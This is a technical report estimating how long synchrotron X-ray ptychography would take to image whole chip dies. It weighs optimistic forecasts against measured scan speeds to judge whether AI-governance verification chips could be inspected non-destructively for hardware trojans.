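# How long it takes to X-ray a whole chip die, and whether every verification chip could be checked

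## How X-rays image a chip and what sets the scan time

A computer chip is a stack of very fine wiring on a piece of silicon. To see what is inside, engineers usually grind the chip away layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope, which is slow and destroys the chip. Since the late 2010s, physicists have also been able to image the wiring with the chip still in one piece, by computing a three-dimensional picture from scattered synchrotron X-rays. A synchrotron is a ring-shaped machine in which magnets bend the path of electrons travelling at nearly the speed of light, which makes them emit X-rays. The sharpest of these pictures cover a patch some tens of micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide. A whole die, the piece of silicon that carries one chip's circuits, has an area of a few square millimetres to about eight square centimetres.

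The gap between imaging a small patch and imaging a whole die matters for arms control as well as for engineering. States that agree to limit AI development would want evidence that the other side is complying. That evidence could come from a verification chip installed in or beside AI hardware, but each side would then have to trust whoever made the chip. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that reliable governance of AI hardware often requires checking that the hardware has no built-in way around the rules. The worry is a hardware trojan, which is a hidden, deliberate change to a chip's circuit that alters what it does or leaks information. A trojan could falsify the evidence or pass the host's secrets to a rival, and in some scenarios one altered chip among many would be enough. Grinding up a chip to check it destroys it, and Harack's group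 knows of no way to prove that the surviving chips match the one destroyed. According to the same report, no non-destructive technique can image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading chip, though inspectors can image simple single-layer chips with much larger features.

### What has to be visible

The working parts of a chip are in a thin region on one face of the silicon. The transistors, which are electrical switches, lie at the bottom of this region, in the surface of the silicon itself. Metal lines run above them in layers, and small vertical plugs called vias join each layer to the next. *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) states that a modern processor has more than 15 such layers. The lines are finest near the transistors and become wider and sparser towards the top, where contact pads connect the chip to its package.

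Manufacturers name each generation of their process, or node, after a length in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). On old nodes the name roughly matched a real dimension. SKY130 is an old node still in use, and SkyWater's *Background* describes it as a hybrid of the 180 and 130 nanometre generations with five levels of metal. Its transistors are shallow. SkyWater's *Criteria & Assumptions* gives a depth of 0.1 micrometres for their current-carrying terminals and about 1 micrometre for the doped wells around them.

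The name of a new node is a poor guide to its size, and the pitch, the distance from one line to the next, is a better one. The trade site Wccftech lists Intel's 18A process with a pitch of 50 nanometres between transistor gates and 32 nanometres between the lowest metal lines, and with 10 to 16 metal layers on the front of the chip. Samavedam's *Innovations to Enable Future Logic* presents a roadmap from the Belgian research centre imec, in which the metal pitch is 20 to 22 nanometres at the 2 nanometre node and 13 to 15 nanometres some generations later. A line is about half a pitch wide, so the thinnest wires in these chips range from 16 nanometres down to about 7. The Swiss government's *New X-ray world record* gives more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre for advanced chips, or over 10 billion per square centimetre.

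All of this fits into a few micrometres of depth. The beam must also pass through the silicon underneath, which is commonly hundreds of micrometres thick and, as Intel (2024) explains, has traditionally been little more than a structural support. Levi and Aeppli put the penetration depth at the Swiss Light Source, the synchrotron of the Paul Scherrer Institute, at only about 30 micrometres. More energetic X-rays go deeper. *Upscaling X-ray nanoimaging to macroscopic specimens* (Du, Di and colleagues, 2021) cites two-dimensional images of copper features taken through 300 micrometres of silicon at 18 nanometre resolution. At lower energies, someone has to remove the package and thin the silicon from behind, so even a "non-destructive" scan can require altering the chip first.

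Chips made on the newest nodes are no longer a thin circuit on thick silicon. Intel now puts the power wiring on the back of the chip. AnandTech's *Intel Details PowerVia Chipmaking Tech* reports that Intel does this by polishing away almost all the silicon beneath the transistors and building metal layers there too. Tiny vias inside every standard cell, the basic building block of a logic circuit, carry the power through (Intel, 2026). An inspector therefore has to image two stacks of wiring, with the transistors between them.

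### From diffraction patterns to a flat picture

No X-ray lens is good enough to magnify these features directly, so physicists use a method called ptychography. They scan a coherent beam over overlapping spots on the chip and compute the picture from the diffraction patterns. A beam is coherent when its waves keep a fixed phase relation across its width, as in a laser pointer but not a light bulb. When the beam passes through the chip, the copper lines scatter it, and the scattered waves interfere to form a diffraction pattern of bright and dark speckles on a detector some metres away.

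*State-of-the-Art High-Resolution 3D X-Ray Microscopy* (Holler, Guizar-Sicairos and Raabe, 2021) describes an early experiment at the Paul Scherrer Institute. The team took a chip from a 110 nanometre node and etched its silicon down to 10 micrometres. A diffractive lens in front of the chip confined the beam to a spot 10 micrometres wide. The stage moved the chip by an average of 3.5 micrometres between exposures, so neighbouring spots overlapped heavily. At each stop, a detector 7.2 metres away recorded one pattern. Covering an area of 500 by 290 micrometres took almost 12,000 patterns. The image showed details of 40 nanometres, 250 times smaller than the spot.

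The computer can reconstruct the image because the spots overlap. A detector counts the photons that land in each pixel but does not record the phase of the waves, which carries much of the information about where things are. One pattern alone would fit many different objects. When the spots overlap, each piece of wiring contributes to several patterns, and the image has to agree with all of them. The computer starts with trial images of the chip and the beam, calculates the patterns they would produce, and corrects the images to better match the recorded patterns. It repeats this, often hundreds of times.

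Since no lens forms the image, the finest detail depends on how far out the detector catches scattered rays. To a good approximation the smallest pixel in the computed image equals

wavelength × distance to the detector ÷ width of the detector.

Levi and Aeppli used a wavelength of 0.21 nanometres and a distance of about 7 metres to reach a target of 13 nanometres. By this formula, that requires a detector about 11 centimetres wide. The formula gives only a limit, because the rays that carry the finest detail are also the weakest and disappear in the noise when there are too few photons.

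### Adding depth, and why a flat die needs a tilt

A single ptychographic image adds up everything the beam passed through, so 15 layers of wiring overlap and the image doesn't show which line belongs to which layer. Tomography, the principle of the hospital CT scanner, separates the layers by computing a three-dimensional image from views taken at many angles. A finer image requires more views. By the usual rule, the Crowther criterion, an object N pixels across needs π/2 × N views, or about 1.6 × N. A pillar 10 micrometres wide, imaged with 10-nanometre pixels, is 1,000 pixels across and needs nearly 1,600 views, each a complete ptychographic scan.

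The first high-resolution experiments used a pillar. Levi, Aeppli and their colleagues bought an Intel Pentium processor for about $50 and cut a cylinder 10 micrometres wide out of it. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming* acknowledges that this preparation was destructive, although the measurement itself was not. Experimenters also have to choose where to cut before they can look inside the chip.

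Rotating a whole die like a pillar does not work, because the X-rays cannot get through it when it is near edge-on. If a chip of thickness t is turned by an angle α away from facing the beam, the X-rays cross t/cos α of material. This path is twice the thickness at 60° and nearly six times the thickness at 80°. Edge-on, it is the full width of the die, which is a centimetre of silicon, while the beam penetrates only some tens of micrometres. The views near edge-on are therefore missing, and the reconstruction lacks a wedge of information.

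Laminography, a form of tomography for flat objects, avoids the edge-on position by tilting the sample and turning it about the axis perpendicular to its surface, like a record on a sloping turntable. *LamNI* (Holler, Odstrčil and colleagues, 2020) describes an instrument at the Swiss Light Source that holds the rotation axis at 61° to the beam. The path through the chip is then about twice its thickness and stays the same throughout the turn, so every view has the same quality. However, the sample must turn through 360° instead of 180°, and a cone of information is still missing. The cone is smaller than the wedge, but it blurs the picture in depth, which makes it harder to tell where one layer ends and the next begins.

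Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2019) used this instrument in *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom* to image a chip from a 16 nanometre node. They made a coarse overview, then imaged a chosen region at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) describes a similar measurement with 2,000 angles, 0.18° apart, and about 200 beam positions at each angle. That makes about 400,000 diffraction patterns for a patch of chip too small to see with the naked eye.

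Ordinary tomography treats each view as a simple shadow. This works only if the object is thinner than the depth of focus, which shrinks with the square of the resolution. For X-rays of 15 kiloelectronvolts, Du and colleagues calculate a depth of focus of 650 micrometres at a resolution of 100 nanometres, but only 6.5 micrometres at 10 nanometres. A beam that crosses a 5 micrometre circuit layer at 61° travels about 10 micrometres through it, which exceeds the depth of focus at the finer resolution. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, extended the usable depth at least tenfold with a reconstruction method that models how the waves travel through the sample.

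### Resolution elements and two reference dies

Resolution is the smallest detail an image distinguishes. Chip microscopists usually give it as a half-period, the width of one line in a pattern of equal lines and gaps, and all resolutions here follow that convention. Wires at a 32 nanometre pitch therefore need a resolution of 16 nanometres or better. A voxel is one cell of the three-dimensional grid on which the computer stores the image. The person running the software chooses its size, which is normally smaller than the resolution. The volume imaged in 2019 had 3,800 × 3,800 × 600 voxels of 13 nanometres, close to 9 billion, but its resolution was 18.9 nanometres, so the voxel count overstates how much detail the image contains.

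A fairer unit is the resolution element, a cube whose side equals the resolution. The same volume holds just under 3 billion of these. Measuring speed in resolution elements per second lets us compare a coarse scan of a large area with a fine scan of a small one. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* reports a rate of 14,000 resolution elements per second.

The number of volume elements in an image of a circuit layer is the layer's area times its depth, divided by the cube of the resolution. Halving the resolution length from 20 to 10 nanometres therefore gives eight times as many elements, and making it ten times smaller gives a thousand times as many.

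The calculations in this report use two hypothetical dies. The large reference die measures one square centimetre, about the size of Apple's M1 processor, and has a circuit layer 5 micrometres deep with the fine wiring of a recent node. The small reference die measures 4 square millimetres and is made on an old node like SKY130, with lines very roughly 150 nanometres wide. Its five levels of metal also fit into about 5 micrometres, so the calculations use the same depth for both dies.

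| Resolution | Elements in the large reference die | Elements in the small reference die |
|---|---|---|
| 100 nm | 500 billion | 20 billion |
| 50 nm | 4 trillion | 160 billion |
| 20 nm | 63 trillion | 2.5 trillion |
| 10 nm | 500 trillion | 20 trillion |
| 4 nm | 7,800 trillion | 310 trillion |

The large die has 25 times the area of the small one and would be scanned at a finer resolution. At 50 nanometres, well below the width of its lines, the small die has 160 billion elements. At 10 nanometres, the large die has about 3,000 times as many, mostly because of the finer resolution. According to Physics Today, even 15 nanometres was not fine enough to capture the transistors in modern chips.

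### What sets the scan time

During a scan the synchrotron delivers photons, the detector records frames and a motorised stage moves the chip. In a continuous scan all of this happens at once, so the slowest process sets the pace:

scan time ≥ the longest of (photon time, frame time, motion time) + overhead.

Photon time is the number of photons the image needs divided by the coherent flux. Coherent flux is the number of photons per second whose waves keep a fixed phase relation across the beam, and ptychography can fully use only these photons. Du and colleagues calculate coherent flux as the brightness of the source times the square of the wavelength. At equal brightness, doubling the photon energy to get through thicker silicon therefore cuts the coherent flux to a quarter. A fourth-generation synchrotron is a storage ring whose very narrow electron beam produces far more coherent flux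 than earlier rings. The plan for the upgraded Swiss Light Source, *SLS-2*, predicted a gain of about 40 times for energetic X-rays.

A brighter X-ray beam shortens the exposure but does not reduce the dose, which is the X-ray energy absorbed per kilogram of material, measured in gray. Du and colleagues assume that a specimen tolerates a billion gray. This limit refers only to visible changes in the structure, so a circuit may not still work after that dose.

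Frame time is the number of diffraction patterns divided by the detector's frame rate, and motion time is the length of the scan path divided by the speed of the stage. Both grow with the number of viewing angles, but photon time in principle does not, because the reconstruction pools the photons from all the views. A thousand faint views can therefore replace a few bright ones without using more photons in total, though they require considerably more frames and stage movement.

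Overhead is scan time in which no useful photons are recorded, such as stage movement, alignment and detector readout. In the older method, step scanning, the stage stops at every spot, and the time it spends moving and settling is overhead. LamNI settles within 40 milliseconds after a typical step. In *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography*, Batey, Rau and Cipiccia (2022) put the best step scans at 5 milliseconds per step, which limits them to 200 frames per second. They reached 9,000 frames per second in short bursts by keeping the sample in motion. But continuous motion smears the patterns. Holler's team used steps for LamNI because a moving sample gives a worse image for the same dose unless it moves by less than one resolution element per frame. Meeting that condition takes a much faster detector and more computing.

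Turning the chip to a new angle between views also adds time. LamNI has to release a brake, float its rotation stage on compressed air, turn it, clamp the position mirrors, realign them and let the air out again. Its fine scanner reaches only 100 micrometres in each direction, so covering a die of one square centimetre takes 10,000 fields, and more with the overlap needed to stitch them together.

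Overhead can take up most of the scan time. The image in *Coherent x-ray magnetic imaging with 5 nm resolution* (2023) took 5 hours and 21 minutes, of which the exposures made up about 41 minutes. Camera readout and pauses, caused largely by inefficient communication between the software and the camera, took more than three hours. Batey and colleagues recorded 600 views of 3,000 positions each at 2,000 frames per second. Recording the frames took 15 minutes, but the scan lasted three hours because the equipment had to stop and write its data. Delays like these are mostly engineering faults that can be removed. In *Fast Ptychographic Near-Field Computed Tomography* (2026), Wirtensohn, Flenner and colleagues cut the overhead of a related technique by a factor of 11 by rotating the sample continuously instead of stopping at each angle.

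Suppose, as an invented example, that a scan needs 10 hours to collect photons, 6 hours to record detector frames and 4 hours to move the sample, plus 3 hours of overhead. The first three happen at the same time, so the scan takes 13 hours, which is the longest of them plus the overhead. A ring with ten times the coherent flux would cut the photon time to 1 hour, but the detector would still need 6, so the scan would take 9 hours. That saves less than a third of the time, and more flux would not shorten the scan further without a faster detector.

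Reconstructing the image also takes time, either during the scan or after it. In the 2,000-angle recipe, the computer ran 1,000 rounds of correction for every view before it could begin to assemble the volume. If the computers keep up with the beamline, they process each view while the next one is being recorded, and only the final assembly adds to the wait. If they fall behind, the inspector must also wait for them to clear the backlog.

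## The view that whole chips will be scanned in hours or days

Some of the people who built these microscopes expected scan times for a whole chip to fall to days or hours. Their main argument was about the time needed to collect enough photons. The beam at the Swiss Light Source had too little coherent flux, and they expected new storage rings and optics to supply thousands of times more. They also expected better stages and electronics to cut the overhead. Their forecasts are for very different areas and resolutions, and those for a whole chip are rarely for the finest resolution.

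### The first forecasts

The forecasts began in March 2017, when the team at the Paul Scherrer Institute published its images of the pillar cut from an Intel processor. Levi predicted in IEEE Spectrum's *3D X-ray Tech for Easy Reverse Engineering of ICs* that after a few more years of such work "you'll pop in your chip and out comes the schematic". Aeppli was more guarded, describing the goal in Piwnicki's *3-D representation of the internal structure of a microchip* as examining entire microchips "within an acceptable measurement time".

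The pillar had taken about 24 hours to measure, at a resolution of 14.6 nanometres, and about as long again to process. Holler, who led the team, thought that better X-ray sources and other equipment could make the imaging 1,000 times faster. Measuring the pillar would then take about a minute and a half. But a die of one square centimetre has the area of more than a million such pillars, so measuring it would still take about three and a half years.

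Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution* reported that the system could image a square 5 micrometres wide in just under a minute. It also gave a more hopeful forecast, that advances in sources and optics would soon allow a square half a millimetre wide, with 10,000 times the area, to be imaged in the same time. That time must be for a single flat view, since the three-dimensional measurement took a whole day.

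### Imaging through the full thickness of the silicon

Besides flux, thinning the silicon is an obstacle, because it makes a large die fragile and hinders cooling if someone wants to run the chip afterwards. Deng, Hong and colleagues (2017) showed in *Nanoscale x-ray imaging of circuit features without wafer etching* that an inspector may be able to leave most of the silicon in place. They used 10-kiloelectronvolt X-rays at the Advanced Photon Source, a synchrotron at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago.

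The team first imaged a test chip from a 65 nanometre node, with eight layers of copper on 300 micrometres of silicon. The circuit was visible, but scratches on the back of the silicon covered the image with stripes. Polishing off 60 micrometres of silicon removed the stripes, and the team resolved details finer than 20 nanometres through the remaining 240 micrometres. In a thinner memory chip, with some of its upper layers polished away, they could make out lines 32 nanometres wide.

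Deng and colleagues expected that continuous scanning, massively parallel computing and a new generation of synchrotrons would make it possible to image entire unetched chips at 10 nanometres or better, and that the chips would still work in electrical tests. They did not say how long a scan would take, and they had made only flat images. Their stage moved the chip 70 nanometres every 30 milliseconds. At that pace, a single flat image of one square centimetre would take about 19 years if the rows of the scan were also 70 nanometres apart.

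### Where 10,000 times more flux would come from

Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues, in *Chip Scan*, a conference paper of 2020, put numbers on the expected gains. They started from two laminography scans of the chip from the 16 nanometre node. The coarse scan covered a square of 300 by 300 micrometres at a resolution of 500 nanometres and took 30 hours. The fine scan covered a circle 40 micrometres across at 19 nanometres and took 60 hours. Holler's group attributed these limits to the shortage of coherent flux, and listed three improvements that would together raise it by a factor of 10,000:

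storage ring (100) × wider bandwidth (10) × better focusing optics (10) = 10,000.

The largest gain comes from the ring. The MAX IV Laboratory in Lund, Sweden, pioneered the fourth-generation design, in which many magnets each bend the electrons only slightly, which keeps the beam narrow. Holler and colleagues put this gain at a factor of 100, but the plan for the Swiss Light Source predicted only about 40, which would lower the product to 4,000.

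Bandwidth is the range of wavelengths that the beamline lets through to the chip. The source emits a band about 1% wide, but most beamlines use crystals that pass a band only about 0.01% wide, as Du and colleagues explain. Mirrors coated with many thin layers pass a wider band. This blurs the diffraction pattern, because each wavelength scatters at slightly different angles, and the reconstruction software has to correct for the blur.

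The remaining factor of 10 comes from the optics that concentrate the beam on the chip. The Swiss microscope used a Fresnel zone plate, a disc of very fine concentric rings, which sends much of the light outside the focus. A Kirkpatrick–Baez system instead uses two curved mirrors, one to focus the beam vertically and one horizontally, and wastes less light.

A new ring therefore provides only the factor of 100, and the rest depends on rebuilding the beamline. Du and colleagues were more cautious about the gain from rebuilding. They also expected a wider band to bring ten times more flux, but they thought the optics between the source and the chip might pass as little as a tenth of the light, which would cancel the gain. The two estimates do not strictly conflict, because Du and colleagues started from the light that the source emits and Holler and colleagues started from the light that an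 existing beamline delivered.

### What the extra flux would buy

Holler and colleagues projected that 10,000 times the flux would give a resolution of 2 nanometres in 60 hours, the time then needed for 19 nanometres. The projection is for the same small circle, and a die of one square centimetre has the area of about 80,000 such circles. At 60 hours each, scanning the whole die at 2 nanometres would take about 540 years. The projection also relied on better reconstruction software, because the depth of focus limited images at the time to 12 nanometres.

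The extra flux could instead be used to scan a larger area. Holler's group projected that they could inspect an entire one-square-millimetre chip at 50-nanometre resolution in less than 30 hours. Two years later, Levi and Aeppli projected that one square centimetre could be scanned at 250-nanometre resolution, also in under 30 hours. Both projections seem to take their 30 hours from the coarse scan, since each projected scan would contain roughly 10,000 times as many resolution elements as the coarse scan did.

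However, the coarse scan is a doubtful starting point. It produced 23 million voxels in 30 hours, while the fine scan produced 8.7 billion in 60, so the coarse scan was almost 200 times slower per voxel, even though coarse images need fewer photons. Something other than flux probably limited the coarse scan's speed, and a brighter beam would not remove that limit.

A resolution of 250 nanometres is too coarse even for the small reference die, whose lines are about 150 nanometres wide, so the scan of a full square centimetre would show little more than the thick upper wiring. A resolution of 50 nanometres would be enough for the small die, and scanning its four square millimetres would take up to 120 hours, or five days, at the projected speed. This forecast is the most relevant to a simple verification chip made on an old node. Dick James of TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to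 analyse them, similarly told IEEE Spectrum in 2017 that he thought the technique would best suit chips from older processes, because an inspector who can see the whole chip can compare it with the original design.

The group published no projection for scanning the large reference die at the resolution of its fine scan, but we can make a rough estimate from the die's area. The die would need 80,000 circular scans, each of which now takes 60 hours at 19 nanometres. If scanning became 10,000 times faster, the whole die would take about 20 days. That is slower than "hours" but would still be remarkable, and it would be possible only if the detector, the stage and the computers all sped up along with the beam.

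Software would then have to check the images, since nobody can inspect billions of transistors by eye. Holler and colleagues tested this by replacing a small patch of the lowest metal layer in the chip's design file with a fake pattern. A program that compared the file with the X-ray image found the mismatch, and it could also detect missing wiring. This was easier than finding a real trojan, because the flaw was in the file rather than the chip and wasn't designed to escape notice. Still, the group thought that X-rays could in principle provide meaningful information about a chip's integrity within a few days.

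Levi and Aeppli went further in 2022. They wrote that mapping a chip's wiring took more than a day, but they expected a few more years of work to cut the time for a whole chip to hours. They did not say at what resolution. The scans that had taken more than a day were the two from 2019, and neither covered a whole chip. At the pace of the coarser scan, a square centimetre would have taken almost four years.

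The microscope's stage could travel over 1.2 by 1.2 centimetres, but in the same article Levi and Aeppli called a complete scan of that area at the highest resolution "impractical" and recommended zooming in on areas of interest. "Entire chips within hours" therefore makes most sense as a forecast of a coarse overview, after which the inspector would scan selected regions finely.

### The shortest estimate and the most demanding goal

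Du and colleagues arrived at a much shorter time by calculating from the physics instead of from an existing microscope. They asked whether X-rays could image objects up to a centimetre across at nanometre resolution, and gave the search for trojans in whole chips as one example. They estimated how many photons it takes to see copper details of 20 nanometres in silicon with a signal five times stronger than the noise. They then divided this by the coherent flux planned for the upgraded synchrotrons at Argonne and Berkeley. For a cylinder as tall as it is wide, the total time is

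time per pixel × (2 × width ÷ resolution)².

Du and colleagues concluded that one might ultimately image a millimetre-sized specimen of copper in silicon in about a minute. A specimen one millimetre wide has 10 billion pixels by this formula, which leaves about 6 billionths of a second for each. The large reference die has about a hundred times the area, so it would need about 100 minutes at 20 nanometres if its pixels took equally long.

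These times cover only the time needed to deliver the photons. They exclude dead time and imaging losses, so they don't predict how long an inspector would wait. Du's group acknowledged that a stage that stops at every spot could never work at such speeds. They called for 256 by 256 pixel detectors that record about a million frames per second, over a hundred times the 9,000 that Batey's team reached in short bursts. Their other headline figure, about a week, is for centimetre-sized biological specimens such as a mouse brain, not chips.

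ISI's *In the News*, from the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California, describes a team that aimed to image a whole chip of one square centimetre within 25 days at a resolution below 10 nanometres. John Damoulakis, who had worked with Deng on the images through thick silicon, led the team. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, funded the work under a programme called RAVEN, which included three other groups.

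The 25 days were a target for the programme, not a result. At 10 nanometres the large reference die has 500 trillion resolution elements, so meeting the target means imaging about 230 million of them per second. The 4-nanometre scan ran at 14,000 per second. The target requires a speed-up of more than 16,000 times, somewhat more than Holler's group expected from the three improvements in flux combined.

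| Forecast or goal | Area | Resolution | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics World, 2017 | 0.25 mm² | not stated | under a minute, probably for one flat view |
| Deng and colleagues, 2017 | entire chip | 10 nm or better | not stated |
| Holler and colleagues, 2020 | circle 40 µm across | 2 nm | 60 hours |
| Holler and colleagues, 2020 | 1 mm² | 50 nm | under 30 hours |
| Du and colleagues, 2021 | specimen about 1 mm wide | 20 nm | about a minute, photon time only |
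| Levi and Aeppli, 2022 | 1 cm² | 250 nm | under 30 hours |
| Levi and Aeppli, 2022 | entire chip | not stated | "within hours" |
| ISI, undated goal | 1 cm² | below 10 nm | 25 days |

### Statements since 2024

The Swiss group has since made more progress on resolution than on area. When they published the 4-nanometre images in 2024, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues anticipated that nanometre resolution and the higher flux of new sources would together have a "revolutionary impact" in electronics and other fields. According to Physics Today, the upgrade of the Swiss Light Source could in theory cut the data collection for the 4-nanometre image from 40 hours to one. That factor of 40 matches the planned rise in the ring's coherent flux. It excludes further gains from bandwidth and optics, and it applies to the same small sample.

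In 2025 Aidukas and colleagues, among them Holler, Levi and Aeppli, were more cautious, writing that such imaging methods "lack the necessary throughput for large-scale microchip inspection". They were describing the methods as they stood and did not withdraw the earlier projections. But three years earlier Levi and Aeppli had expected that "the next few years" would bring scans of whole chips within hours, and the group gave no new date. They proposed measuring less rather than relying on flux alone. Manufacturers build chips in flat layers, so the structure differs predictably between the horizontal and vertical directions, and a scan designed around this could collect its data faster and with a lower dose.

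## The view that whole-die scans at transistor resolution remain impractical

The case against these forecasts is based on measured speeds instead of planned improvements. At the pace of the sharpest scans of real chips, a die of one square centimetre would take nearly five centuries to scan at 19 nanometres and almost 18,000 years at 4 nanometres. Even a microscope 10,000 times faster would need nearly two years for the 4-nanometre scan. The argument is mostly arithmetic, and many of its numbers come from the people who made the forecasts.

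### Flat images are the fastest

Holler and colleagues report that the Swiss team's flat image of a chip from the 110-nanometre node, published in 2014, covered 500 by 290 micrometres and took 70 minutes. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *The Eiger self-portrait* gives a resolution of 41 nanometres and a speed above 25,000 resolution elements per second. In a flat image, each element is a square, not a cube. The average over the full 70 minutes is about 20,000 elements per second, so the higher figure probably leaves out some overhead. A one-square-centimetre die has the area of 690 such images, so a single flat view of it would take 34 days at the same rate.

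Argonne has since made larger and faster images. In *High-speed and Large Field-of-view Imaging via X-ray Fly-scan Ptychography*, Jiang, Deng and colleagues imaged a 550 by 600 micrometre area of a chip and could distinguish features 38 nanometres apart. The image is black where solder bumps, the small balls of metal that connect a chip to its package, absorbed most of the X-rays. An inspector would have to remove the bumps to see the circuit behind them, because a longer scan would not reveal it.

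*The Velociprobe* describes a microscope that the same laboratory built for continuous scanning. It imaged a chip at 10-nanometre resolution with the detector running at 3,000 frames per second, covering 90,000 resolution elements per second. One square centimetre contains a trillion elements of that size, so one flat view would take about 129 days at that rate.

These speeds have not carried over to three dimensions. Jiang, Deng and colleagues later added a rotating stage to the Velociprobe and imaged copper sulphide particles (*High-speed Three-dimensional Imaging at the Nanoscale via Fly-scan Ptycho-tomography*, 2020). They recorded 333 views, each 30 by 15 micrometres, in just under three hours. But the detector ran at 500 frames per second, a sixth of its top speed, and the resolution was about 30 nanometres instead of 10.

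New instruments are not necessarily fast. *The hard X-ray ptychography endstation at the Taiwan Photon Source* reports a two-dimensional resolution of 6.9 nanometres at 415 resolution elements per second. Its seven-minute scan covered about 8 square micrometres, and at that rate a two-dimensional image of the large reference die would take 160 years. The microscope still stops at every spot, and its builders are adding continuous scanning to reduce the time lost between spots.

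### Scans in three dimensions

The pillar from the Intel processor was 10 micrometres wide and took about 24 hours to image at a resolution of 14.6 nanometres. That resolution was good enough for much of the wiring, but it gave only "a fairly blurry image" of the transistor parts, according to IEEE Spectrum. If the imaged part was 5 micrometres tall, the microscope covered roughly 1,500 resolution elements (14.6-nanometre cubes) per second.

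The 2019 laminography scans covered more. Holler and colleagues report in the supplement to their paper that they recorded 2,872 views for the fine scan, with 485 diffraction patterns per view, at 67 seconds per view. That adds up to 53 hours, though other accounts of the same scan give two days or 60 hours. The chip was 2.5 millimetres square, and the team had polished its silicon down to 20 micrometres.

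The fine scan covered a circular area 40 micrometres across and about 4 micrometres deep, which holds about 740 million elements 18.9 nanometres wide. The grid of nearly 9 billion voxels extends beyond this circle, so it overstates what the team measured. Over 53 hours, the rate works out to about 3,900 elements per second, while the group's own round figure is 5,000. Both rates are slightly too high because they ignore the blur in depth from the missing cone.

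The 30-hour coarse scan covered 25 separate patches at each of 300 angles, taking 14 seconds to record 35 patterns per patch. Each pattern took 0.4 seconds, about three times as long as in the fine scan, which is another sign that something other than flux limited the coarse scan's speed.

Argonne scanned a larger piece of a 16 nanometre chip in much less time. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography* (2022) describes a 12.5-hour scan of a piece 25.1 by 93.2 micrometres and 3.92 micrometres deep. The team used the Velociprobe and turned the sample by up to 70.4° in either direction. Each view took 129 seconds and required about 60,000 patterns, so the scan produced roughly 21 million patterns, 15 times as many as the Swiss fine scan.

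This scan covered eight times as much area per hour as the Swiss one, but its resolution is harder to judge. The final image has 14-nanometre voxels, but a neural network trained on similar chips had doubled the number of pixels along each side of every view, so the detail in the measured data may have been closer to 28 nanometres. At this rate, scanning one square centimetre would take about 61 years.

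### How burst ptychography reached 4 nanometres

After the pillar scan of 2017, the Swiss team's resolution stayed near 15 nanometres for years. Holler recalls in the Paul Scherrer Institute's news release that better equipment and software gained a nanometre or two at most. In 2021 the team began a systematic search for the cause. The first clue was that shorter exposures gave sharper diffraction patterns. The X-ray beam was wobbling slightly, so long exposures blurred the pattern.

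Short exposures avoid the blur but collect too few photons. Burst ptychography uses a faster detector to record many short frames at each spot instead of one long one. Software works out where the beam was in each frame, adds together the frames with the same beam position, and reconstructs an image of the chip from these sums. The sums contain as many photons as a long exposure would, but without most of the blur.

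Older software could also correct for a wobbling beam, using a method called mixed-state ptychography, but it has to infer the movement from a single blurred pattern. A burst records the movement directly. Aidukas and colleagues say this makes the reconstruction simpler, though the detector produces far more data.

The team used this method to image part of a chip from a 7 nanometre node at a resolution of 4 nanometres, sharp enough to study individual transistors. They used an ion beam to cut out a sample less than 5 micrometres across and mounted it on a pin. Collecting the data took 40 hours, according to Physics Today. At the reported 14,000 elements per second, 40 hours yields about 2 billion elements, or 130 cubic micrometres, which is about the volume of a pillar just under 5 micrometres wide and 6 or 7 tall.

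Burst ptychography improved speed as well as sharpness, running 170 times as fast as an earlier scan at 7 nanometres. But forecasts based on flux call for caution, because an unsteady beam had limited the resolution, and a brighter ring would not by itself have steadied it. However, the solution was a detector and an algorithm, and Holler told Physics Today that it could improve the resolution at any existing ptychography beamline with enough computing power.

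### From a patch to a die

The time to scan a whole die is its number of resolution elements divided by the measured speed. The large reference die has a volume of 500 million cubic micrometres. Each resolution element is a cube 18.9 nanometres wide, with a volume of 6.75 millionths of a cubic micrometre, so the die contains 74 trillion of them. At 5,000 per second, the scan takes 15 billion seconds, or about 470 years.

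As a check, scaling by area gives about 440 years for the die's 80,000 circles at 48 hours each, or 540 years at 60 hours each. The two methods agree well enough, given that the circuit in the real scan was a micrometre shallower than the reference die.

At 4 nanometres the die contains 7,800 trillion elements. Dividing by 14,000 per second gives 560 billion seconds, or about 17,700 years.

The largest dies take longer to scan. A standard lithography machine, which prints the circuit pattern onto the silicon, exposes a field of 26 by 33 millimetres at a time. A die that fills this field has an area of 8.6 square centimetres, so each scan takes 8.6 times as long as for a die of one square centimetre. The last column of the table assumes the full 10,000-fold gain that Holler's group projected.

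| Die | Resolution | Elements | At measured speed | 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 18.9 nm | 74 trillion | 470 years | 17 days |
| 1 cm² | 4 nm | 7,800 trillion | 17,700 years | 1.8 years |
| 8.6 cm² | 18.9 nm | 640 trillion | 4,000 years | 5 months |
| 8.6 cm² | 4 nm | 67,000 trillion | 152,000 years | 15 years |

All these times hold only if the microscope runs without a break, spends no time on overlap between neighbouring fields, and keeps up its speed over a whole tilted die. The 4-nanometre speed, however, comes from a free-standing pillar.

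Scanning a die at 19 nanometres would take seventeen days, which would be expensive, but a state could do it for a few important chips. However, that resolution shows most of the wiring but not the details of the transistors, and it is already too coarse for the thinnest wires of the newest nodes. Scanning at 4 nanometres can fairly be called impractical, because a medium-sized die would take nearly two years even with the full projected gain.

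Between the 2017 pillar scan and the 2024 burst scan, speed in elements per second rose about tenfold, while the elements became much smaller. If speed kept rising tenfold every seven years, a 10,000-fold gain would take 28 years. This is a rough guide, because progress may not be steady, and a new storage ring brings much of its gain at once.

### The scans of 2025 and 2026

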